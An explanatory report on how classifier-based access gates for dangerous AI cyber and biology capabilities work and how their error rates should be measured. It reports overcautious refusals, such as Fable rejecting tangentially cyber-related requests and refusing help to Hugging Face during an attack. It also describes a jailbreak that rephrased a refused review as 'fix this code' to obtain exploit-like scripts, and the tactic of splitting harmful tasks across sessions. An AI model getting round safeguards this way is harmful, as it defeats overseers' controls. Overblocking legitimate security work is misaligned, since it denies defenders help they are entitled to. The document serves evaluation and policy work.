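# Validating Classifier-Based Access Gates for Dangerous AI Capabilities

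## What is an access gate, and what does it decide?

An access gate is the system that decides whether a user, or a single request, reaches a restricted capability of an AI model. Developers build gates around their strongest language models because those models can find and exploit software flaws or help with work on dangerous pathogens, and because people with ordinary jobs need much of the same ability. Gates rely mostly on safeguard classifiers, which are automated models that score a request, a response or a whole exchange for danger. They also use checks on who is asking.

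Suppose a security engineer asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic sells to the general public, to write a working exploit for a flaw in her own company's software so she can show her managers that the flaw is real. A classifier flags the request, and Anthropic re-runs it on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. She sees a notice of the switch and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains this procedure to users. The switch happens without anyone reviewing her case or accusing her of anything.

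Engineers complained as soon as Anthropic released the first version, Fable 5, in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, said that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026). Text in a blog post can trigger a rejection because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, as well as what the user types.

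### Why gate a capability instead of removing it?

Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so training a dangerous skill out of a model would also take it away from defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The answer could lead to a patch or to a break-in. Requests whose answers could serve either legitimate work or an attack are called dual-use, and they are common in security work. Penetration testers attack systems with the owner's permission, and malware analysts take apart hostile programs to learn how they work.

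Removing the capability would therefore hurt defenders considerably. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security testing, to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rates as high severity, and Mozilla has already fixed many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). By contrast, when OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused requests to help with the response. Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. This lends some support to OpenAI's argument, made that February, that a developer that withholds cyber capabilities from everyone may mainly hurt defenders, because many developers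 will soon offer models with those capabilities, some of them free to download.

The argument is weaker in biology, where a single success could be catastrophic. Anthropic gives that as its reason for accepting the disruption to legitimate researchers. Fable's classifiers block a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, and the company advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on the model for now.

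A developer that gates a capability has to decide which requests to gate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts risky cyber requests into three categories. "Low risk dual use" covers educational or legitimate security help that an attacker could conceivably reuse. "High risk dual use" covers complex exploitation techniques, automated vulnerability research and scanning on a large scale. "Harmful actions" covers activity aimed at other people's systems, such as creating working malware or stealing credentials. OpenAI's policy is to help anyone with low-risk requests and to disallow harmful actions for everyone. The gate is for high-risk dual use, where the right answer depends on who is asking and why, which is often unclear from the text of the request.

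### The path of a request

Before the model reads a request, the gate can check whether the user has logged in, whether the developer has vetted her, and what her account has been doing lately. These facts can affect which requests the model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, including most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer.

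Next, one classifier scores the input, and another scores the output or the whole exchange. Input checks alone are not enough because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer, and a coding agent may work for hours from one prompt. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex covers prompts, responses and tool calls (commands the model sends to other software). Its quick topic filter passes cyber content to a slower reasoning model. Output checks can cut an answer off partway through, and Anthropic charges for whatever the model had produced by then.

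The model's own training is a separate layer. Developers train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests, so a model can refuse a request even when no classifier has fired, and the user may not be able to tell which layer was responsible. Anyone testing a gate must be able to distinguish the two, because if the model itself refuses most malicious requests, testers can overlook that the classifier catches few of them.

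One of four things can then happen: the model answers the request, the gate refuses it, the gate falls back by sending it to a less capable model, or the case goes to a person.

The same flag can produce different outcomes in different products. Fallback is the default in Anthropic's own apps, but if a user switches it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Customers who reach Fable through the programming interface (API) get only a stop signal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Fallback is gentler than refusal, but its safety depends on the weaker model lacking the dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so the engineer's request may fail a second time.

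Human review usually comes after the automated decision. At OpenAI, expert reviewers look at accounts that have collected strikes over time. They judge a pattern of use long after an automated system has answered the engineer's single request.

### Requests, accounts and users

A gate makes decisions at three levels, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

A request-level decision applies to one exchange. If the engineer's exploit request is sent to a weaker model, her next question, about a spreadsheet, still goes to the stronger one. (Anthropic's apps are a partial exception, since after a fallback they stay on Opus until the user switches back.) The harm from a mistake is small and local. But an attacker can break a job into harmless-looking pieces, and a classifier that processes one piece at a time is unlikely to detect the attack. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes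 users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

Account-level decisions address this by adding up evidence over time, but one mistake can affect many requests or people. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warns that a high volume of apparently risky requests can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends for a while, including requests unrelated to security or biology. An API account may also serve thousands of people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that one customer's suspicious traffic can cause a whole organisation to lose access to the model, unless the organisation labels each end user with a separate identifier. The same document mentions a seven-day period for such limits and an appeal to customer support. OpenAI adds request-level blocks for customers whose traffic it does not retain, presumably because reviewers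 would have little history to examine.

User-level decisions concern the person or organisation behind the account. The developer checks an identity or a profession, often through a trusted access programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards or stronger models. The engineer can show who she is only at this level. Vetted accounts also become a new target, since a thief who steals the login gains the user's privileges.

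### Counting the mistakes

A classifier scores each request and acts when the score is above a threshold. To illustrate the effect of a given threshold with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious and that a referee knows which ones. "Stops" here includes fallback, because either way the request does not reach the restricted capability.

| | Gate stops it | Gate lets it through | Total |
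|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are malicious (100 in 10,000, or 1%). The miss rate is the share of malicious requests that the gate lets through (10 in 100, or 10%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the gate stops (198 in 9,900, or 2%). The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier acts on, rightly or wrongly (288 in 10,000, or 2.9%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are malicious (90 in 288, or 31%).

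How good the gate looks depends on which figure from the table a developer reports. It stops only 2% of legitimate requests, but more than two thirds of the requests it stops are legitimate.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the gate catches 98 of the 100 malicious requests but also stops 990 legitimate ones. The miss rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the false positive rate rises to 10% and precision drops to 9%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier or more information about the user.

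A gate's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per user. If a gate wrongly stops 1% of legitimate requests, an engineer who sends 200 legitimate requests a week should expect about two wrongful stops a week. The share of users whom that gate wrongly stops at least once could be very high.

### Two gates in operation

OpenAI launched its cyber gate on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gave no figure. Affected accounts could regain the stronger model by joining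 the trusted access programme. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice when rerouting happened. The notice matters because users who do not know that a weaker model answered cannot report mistaken rerouting.

OpenAI published its own error figures for the reasoning model that makes the finer judgement. On user prompts, the monitor had a recall of 77.8% (recall is 100% minus the miss rate) and a precision of 37.1%. On the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%, so roughly three in four flagged responses did not belong in the gated or forbidden categories. OpenAI built the test from hard material, including borderline cases and jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards) that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. They do reflect OpenAI's stated choice to give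 up precision for recall, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses.

OpenAI also said in February that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, and it has carried out part of that plan. In the summer, a single request to GPT-5.6 or a response from it could trigger an additional check, after which the answer either continued or was replaced by a message that the content could not be shown. Users could choose to retry on a weaker model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently. But account-level triggers remained, and in late 2026 the API still suspends access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI now also divides access by user. Astra, released in September, is its broadly deployed model and the first that it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber,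 a version of Astra with further security training, to selected customers it had approved.

Anthropic initially divided access by user. In June 2026 it released one model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong classifiers, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers and had some safeguards lifted. The 5.1 versions followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Because the weights are the same, anyone who gets past all of Fable's extra safeguards effectively has Mythos.

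At the June launch, Anthropic, Fable's developer, reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This flag rate does not measure how often the gate stops legitimate security work. If such work made up 4% of sessions, the gate could stop all of it and the overall rate could still be under 5%. Anthropic tells users with routine cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates.

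Fable's gate has changed since June. Version 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though it also chose a wider safety margin, meaning the range of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. By October, flagged biology requests fell back to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's billing rules are one of the few indications of how error rates differ between categories. Anthropic charges for biology requests blocked before any output because it says its false positive rates are lowest in biology and two other categories. Cyber is not one of those three categories, and Anthropic does not charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point.

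The classifiers now also apply to models other than Fable. Anthropic warns users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that requests for exploits or penetration testing may fall back to Opus 4.8. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was still restricted to certain US organisations in Anthropic's trusted access programmes, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Google's closest equivalent seems to be Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and patches vulnerabilities. Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here* lists it as a limited-access pilot, so the gate applies to users. Google does not appear to have published a description of request classifiers or a fallback comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

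## What counts as a mistake by the gate?

The invented example of 10,000 requests assumed that the 100 malicious ones were already known. Real requests don't come labeled, so before a developer can calculate a miss rate or a false positive rate, someone has to label a sample of them by whether the gate should stop them or let them through. Researchers call these labels the ground truth, which makes them sound more certain than they are. People decide on the labels, and a wrong label makes a correct decision by the gate look like a mistake.

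### Where the labels come from

Labelling usually begins with a written set of rules. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, hence the name Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers check both prompts and responses for restricted content, according to Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks. A developer can use the same rules to train a classifier and to grade it. This keeps training and grading consistent, but the grade then measures only how well the classifier learned the rules. If the rules wrongly prohibit a harmless activity, the classifier scores well for blocking it.

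Experts then have to apply the rules to particular cases. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of safeguards against risks to national security and public safety, contains 500 hostile prompts from experts. Each comes with a harmless version and four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the model's answer. Narrow questions help because graders agree more readily on whether an answer contains a particular step than on whether it is dangerous. The harmless versions help testers see whether a safeguard responds to the danger or merely to the topic.

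Experts can still disagree, and a simple percentage hides this when few requests are dangerous. Suppose two experts label the same 1,000 requests. Each would block 40, but only 20 requests are on both lists. They agree on 960 of the 1,000, or 96%, mostly because nearly everything is obviously harmless. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement two people would reach by chance if each blocked 4% of requests at random:

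κ = (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A classifier that reproduces the first expert's labels exactly makes no mistakes when judged by them, but it misses 20 of the 40 requests that her colleague labeled dangerous, a miss rate of 50%.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its labellers agree on cyber or biology requests, which makes their published error rates harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI reported a precision of 37.1% for its cyber monitor on user prompts, but some of the apparent false alarms may have been requests that a second expert would have flagged.

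### Four categories of cyber request

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit during a penetration test | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
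| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services a company exposes to the public internet | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits an activity when it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. The prohibited category still includes things defenders do regularly, such as evading antivirus software to test it, and Anthropic says it may add or remove activities over time.

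Developers can classify the same activity differently. Anthropic counts scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk, while OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.3-Codex put large-scale scanning in the high-risk category. If both companies' gates let the same large scan through, it could count as a miss at OpenAI and a correct decision at Anthropic. To compare the two miss rates, an evaluator would first have to relabel both sets of requests under one set of rules.

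Whether a miss counts as a mistake also depends on the classifier's scope. Anthropic did not design its cyber classifiers to catch ordinary fraud, cheating in games or the automated solving of captchas, and it leaves some of these to separate classifiers. A tester who includes such requests in a set of attacks will record misses on requests that the cyber classifier was not meant to catch.

### One log, two false positive rates

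Anthropic blocks the probably harmless requests in its safety margin so that the classifier misses fewer dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin also helps because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the margin and not the dangerous capabilities beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

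When the gate stops a request inside the margin, it does what the developer intended, but the engineer who sent the request considers it a mistake. Some invented figures illustrate how much the two views can differ.

| Requests | Sent | Stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless, inside the margin | 300 | 270 |
| Harmless, outside the margin | 9,600 | 48 |

The gate stopped 48 of the 9,600 requests that the developer's policy allows, an error rate of 0.5%. If stopping any harmless request counts as a mistake, the gate wrongly stopped 318 of 9,900, or 3.2%. Both rates are correct. The developer can use the lower one to check how well the classifier follows the policy, and users can use the higher one to see how much the policy burdens them.

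Only the higher figure, which counts harmless requests blocked inside the margin, is a false positive rate in the ordinary sense. The lower figure leaves those blocks out, so a developer could widen the margin, stop far more harmless work and still report no change in it. Anthropic calls blocks inside the margin "false positives", as users would. A published rate means little unless the developer also states how it labelled the requests in the margin.

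### When the text cannot settle the label

A penetration tester with a signed contract and a criminal could both send the exact request "get administrator access to this server and see how far into the network you can go". The work is a crime unless the server's owner has authorised it. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses in its high-risk category generally differ in who is doing the work and under what authority.

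Suppose ten users send the same high-risk request, nine of them authorised testers and one an intruder. An expert who sees only the text can label the request high-risk, but not malicious or legitimate. A classifier given only the text will score all ten the same, however much it is trained, so it must either wrongly stop the nine testers or let the intruder through. Adding "I have permission" to the prompt changes little, since the intruder can type that too. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block the whole category for the time being, accepting that the gate will stop authorised testers.

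Watching an account over time gives a reviewer more evidence, though some of the obvious signs are weak. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Risk level was also unrelated to whether an attacker used a chat window, the API or a coding tool. The stage of the attack was more informative, since many accounts (560) used AI to write malware but only 54 used it to move around inside a network after breaking in, and the more dangerous attackers concentrated on demanding work of that sort.

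Labels like these are based on a pattern of conduct, so they are more reliable than labels on single prompts. But the study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it cannot be used to find what the gate missed. It also compares attackers only with one another, not with legitimate users such as authorised penetration testers, who move around inside networks too.

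### Could other models already do it?

For one activity, finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic's label depends on what other models can do. A search is high-risk if it would find flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and low-risk if those models could find them too. This tests uplift, meaning what a model adds to what a malicious user could already do with other tools. A tester applies it by giving the same task to the other models and comparing the results. If the other models also succeed, blocking the request does little to hinder attackers and denies defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw.

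Labels based on uplift go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have helped an attacker a lot. If the model did the same thing today, the attacker would gain nothing, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. A developer that tests its gate on a fixed set of labelled requests therefore has to reassess uplift as other models improve, or the test will count harmless answers as misses. Policy can also change. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

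The test is also hard to apply in advance. A request to check some code reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would spot. A classifier that scores the request cannot distinguish these cases, so a tester can often assign the label only after seeing what the model found.

Testers also have to choose what to compare the model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, treats the choice of baseline as an open question. If a weaker model finds the same flaw once in fifty attempts, or only with an expert guiding it, one tester might say that it can already do the task and another that it cannot. They would then label the same request differently.

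### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement about how to classify one bypass kept Anthropic's strongest public model offline for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the researchers' paper. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter post highly critical of the government, quotes her at length. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and then, in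 several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

Anthropic calls the result a demonstration of an exploit, and Moussouris calls it a set of patch tests. Both can be right, because a script that tests a patch may have to try the attack that the patch should stop.

Amazon took its concerns to senior officials. Press reports collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* disagree about what followed. Officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the company's position said it had 90 minutes to do so and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models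 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter included no specific details of the security concern.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic in effect ran the uplift test. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos unusual. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed. But Moussouris also thought the finding should never have triggered an export control. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed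 that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

The government also had a case. Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too great a cyber risk for public release. The Center for AI Safety argued in *AISN #75* that the danger to national security was foreseeable if users could easily get past the safeguards. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the warning came from what the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner", and Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass or disable the model. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised the matter with it.

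Anthropic's comparison also has a gap. If Moussouris's account is right, the Amazon researchers worked with known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. The comparison shows that Fable offered no uplift on those flaws, but it does not show what "fix this code" would have produced on code containing a flaw that only a Mythos-level model can find. To learn that, a tester would have to give Fable such code with the same wording, then compare the share of flaws it found with the shares that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 found. Anthropic's public account describes no such test.

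The rules that Anthropic published in July apply the uplift test to finding vulnerabilities, but they class exploit development as high-risk dual use, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. By that standard, the exploit demonstration was a minor miss, unless a script for testing a patch does not count as an exploit.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, the government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is the developer's own figure for one technique it already knew about, so we can infer little from it about other wordings. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders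 seem to have only Anthropic's summary of this opinion. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Anthropic acknowledges that the retrained classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though debugging is on its own list of benign uses. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the retraining raised the false positive rate for users and prevented very little harm. It may have provided some real protection if the officials were right to worry about harder code. Nobody has published the evidence that would show which of them was right.

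### Would a severity scale have settled it?

Anthropic said the episode had shown that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

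| Axis | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets expert-level help beyond existing tools | None on the flaws in the report, by Anthropic's account |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works on many targets and types of attack | Worked on several flaws; wider reach unclear |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | Several manual steps, by Moussouris's account |
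| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | An everyday phrase |

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever it would score on the other axes. If the company's comparison with weaker models is sound and complete, the Amazon bypass belongs at that level. But if a government scorer had given it a one for capability gain, because the technique might also work on harder code, the other axes would count too. Discoverability would score at or near the maximum, since any programmer might type "fix this code". The rating therefore depends heavily on the score for capability gain, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

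The draft also lets a scorer raise the final level if the calculation seems to underestimate the real-world risk, but never lower it. It does not specify who makes that judgement. An official could have accepted all four of Anthropic's scores and still declared the bypass serious.

On 12 June, the scale would have helped both sides see that they should run the same task on other models. But the review of the evidence took about two weeks, and the government acted three days after the model's release. Officials cannot use a severity score to decide what to do with a public model while they are still waiting for the score.

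Anthropic's draft scale also reflects its position in the dispute, because capability gain comes first and can override everything else. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, uses a formula that leaves out gain over existing tools. The share of AI vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models affected for 15%, and the number of subjects the technique can cover and the fidelity of the output for 30% each. Working on every company's models raises a technique's score under this formula but could lower it under Anthropic's draft, because it suggests that attackers could use another company's model instead.

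CNAS proposed a process to go with its four axes. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each reported jailbreak, reproduce it along with variants, and test it on models from across the industry. This would have addressed two weaknesses in the evidence about Fable: the developer ran the published comparison, and that comparison covered only the flaws Amazon had chosen.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The framework scores four similar factors from zero to three, and capability gain again limits the overall rating. The top score for gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. To award or rule out that score for Fable, a tester would have to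 compare Fable with Mythos on tasks hard enough to tell the two apart. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

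## What do error rates mean when misuse is rare?

In the earlier invented example, 1 request in 100 was malicious, and 31% of the requests the gate stopped were malicious. Serious misuse of a public model is probably much rarer. If so, even a classifier with tiny error rates will stop more legitimate requests than malicious ones. People who look only at the error rates tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

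### A worked example

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate (written π), the false positive rate (FPR) and recall, the share of malicious requests that the gate catches. Bayes' rule combines them:

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the gate stops rightly. The denominator adds the share that it stops wrongly.

In an illustrative case, a model receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. The gate catches 95% of the malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, so it stops 1 in 2,000 legitimate requests.

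- Malicious requests: 100 a day. The gate stops 95 and misses 5.
- Legitimate requests: 9,999,900 a day. The gate stops 0.05% of them, or about 5,000.
- Precision: 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

Fewer than 1 in 50 of the stopped requests are malicious. Catching the other five attacks would raise this share, called precision, only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 16%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate also limits the usefulness of software that monitors computer networks for break-ins.

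Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the gate falls back to a weaker model, 5,000 legitimate requests out of 10 million get a weaker answer, which a developer might well accept. If the developer suspended an account after a single flag, it would be wrong about 98% of the time. Human reviewers who checked every flag would spend nearly all their time on innocent users.

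### How the base rate changes the answer

Here is the same gate on the same 10 million requests, with different amounts of misuse.

| Malicious share | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the traffic is legitimate in every row. One attacker whose script sends 10,000 requests in a day could raise precision from 2% to about 66% without any change to the classifier.

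Developers do not appear to have published a base rate for serious cyber or biological misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real chat traffic. At that rate, the gate in the example would have a precision of 99%. The benchmark's own example, which assumes a much weaker detector, gives 44%. But the 8% covers all malicious queries, and a gate for exploit writing or pathogen work targets only a small part of them.

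Precision also depends on what legitimate users are doing. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents that attackers had taken over. With attacks at 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A gate's precision could therefore be lower on a product that security engineers use than on a general chatbot with the same rate of misuse.

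A second flag on the same user may add a lot of evidence or very little. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and the gate flags two requests from the same person. If the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that she is malicious is 2% after the first flag and about 97% after the second. But a penetration tester whose first request set off the classifier will probably set it off again for the same reason, so her second flag is weak evidence of malice. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. How well waiting works for an AI gate would depend on how independent its mistakes are.

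### Choosing a threshold by cost

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives measured examples of the tradeoff between misses and false positives. Raising the threshold of the researchers' own classifier from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the share of jailbreaks it caught from 71.2% to 59.5%. Two existing detectors in the study erred in opposite directions. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of attacks hidden in documents and other outside text. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless as a gate.

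If a developer can put a cost on each kind of mistake, choosing between such compromises is a matter of arithmetic. Let F be the cost of wrongly stopping a legitimate request and M the cost of missing a malicious one. If a request has probability p of being malicious, stopping it saves p × M on average and costs (1 − p) × F. The developer should stop it when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the gate should stop any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. By that standard, a gate with a precision of 2% might be too lenient.

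A developer rarely knows p for a single request, but it can compare two thresholds on labelled data. Suppose that a lower threshold in the worked example would catch 99 of the 100 malicious requests instead of 95, but would wrongly stop 50,000 legitimate ones instead of 5,000. That is 45,000 more wrongful stops for four more catches, or 11,250 for each extra malicious request caught. The lower threshold is worth using only if missing a malicious request is at least 11,250 times as bad as stopping a legitimate one.

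*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set the threshold of a cyber-misuse detector by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative weight of each individual error depends on how rare misuse is. If 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, one percentage point of false positives represents about 100,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. A single miss then counts about 10,000 times as much as a single false positive on ordinary traffic, even though the false-positive rate has ten times the weight.

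The researchers considered it acceptable to flag harmless security questions occasionally. They set the threshold using data that contained no such questions. Google reported that in later tests, the selected detector flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

### What does a miss cost?

The cost of a missed request (M) is much harder to estimate than the cost of a wrongful stop (F). Most missed requests probably lead to nothing, while a few might contribute to a disaster. Suppose, only for illustration, that a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage and that a wrongful stop costs a user $1 of lost time. If one missed request in a million leads to such an attack, a miss costs $10,000 on average, and the lower threshold is not quite worth it. If one in 100,000 does, a miss costs $100,000 on average, and the lower threshold is clearly worth it. The choice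 of threshold therefore depends on which probability is closer to the truth, and nobody has the data to tell.

Larger guesses soon lead to odd results. At $100,000 per miss, the developer should stop any request with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious. That is the base rate in the worked example, so the gate would have to stop every request more suspicious than average. Someone who thinks a pandemic could cost far more than $10 billion would have to stop even more requests. Many people would take this as a reason not to multiply tiny, guessed probabilities by huge costs. Others would reply that ignoring the probabilities amounts to guessing that they are zero.

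The other inputs are also open to dispute. A blocked attacker can try again or use another company's model, so one catch prevents less than the full expected damage. A wrongful stop can cost far more than $1 if it delays a patch. At a lower base rate, with 10 malicious requests a day instead of 100, the lower threshold would catch only 0.4 more a day, so it would be justified only if a miss were at least about 112,500 times as bad as a wrongful stop. The two errors also harm different people, because legitimate users bear the false positives and the public bears the misses.

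In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic limited false positives instead of choosing a value for M, the weight given to a miss. They set the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed caps. One cap allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Outsiders can check a cap more easily than a guess about disasters. But a cap still implies a value for M, because the developer could have caught a few more attacks by raising it.

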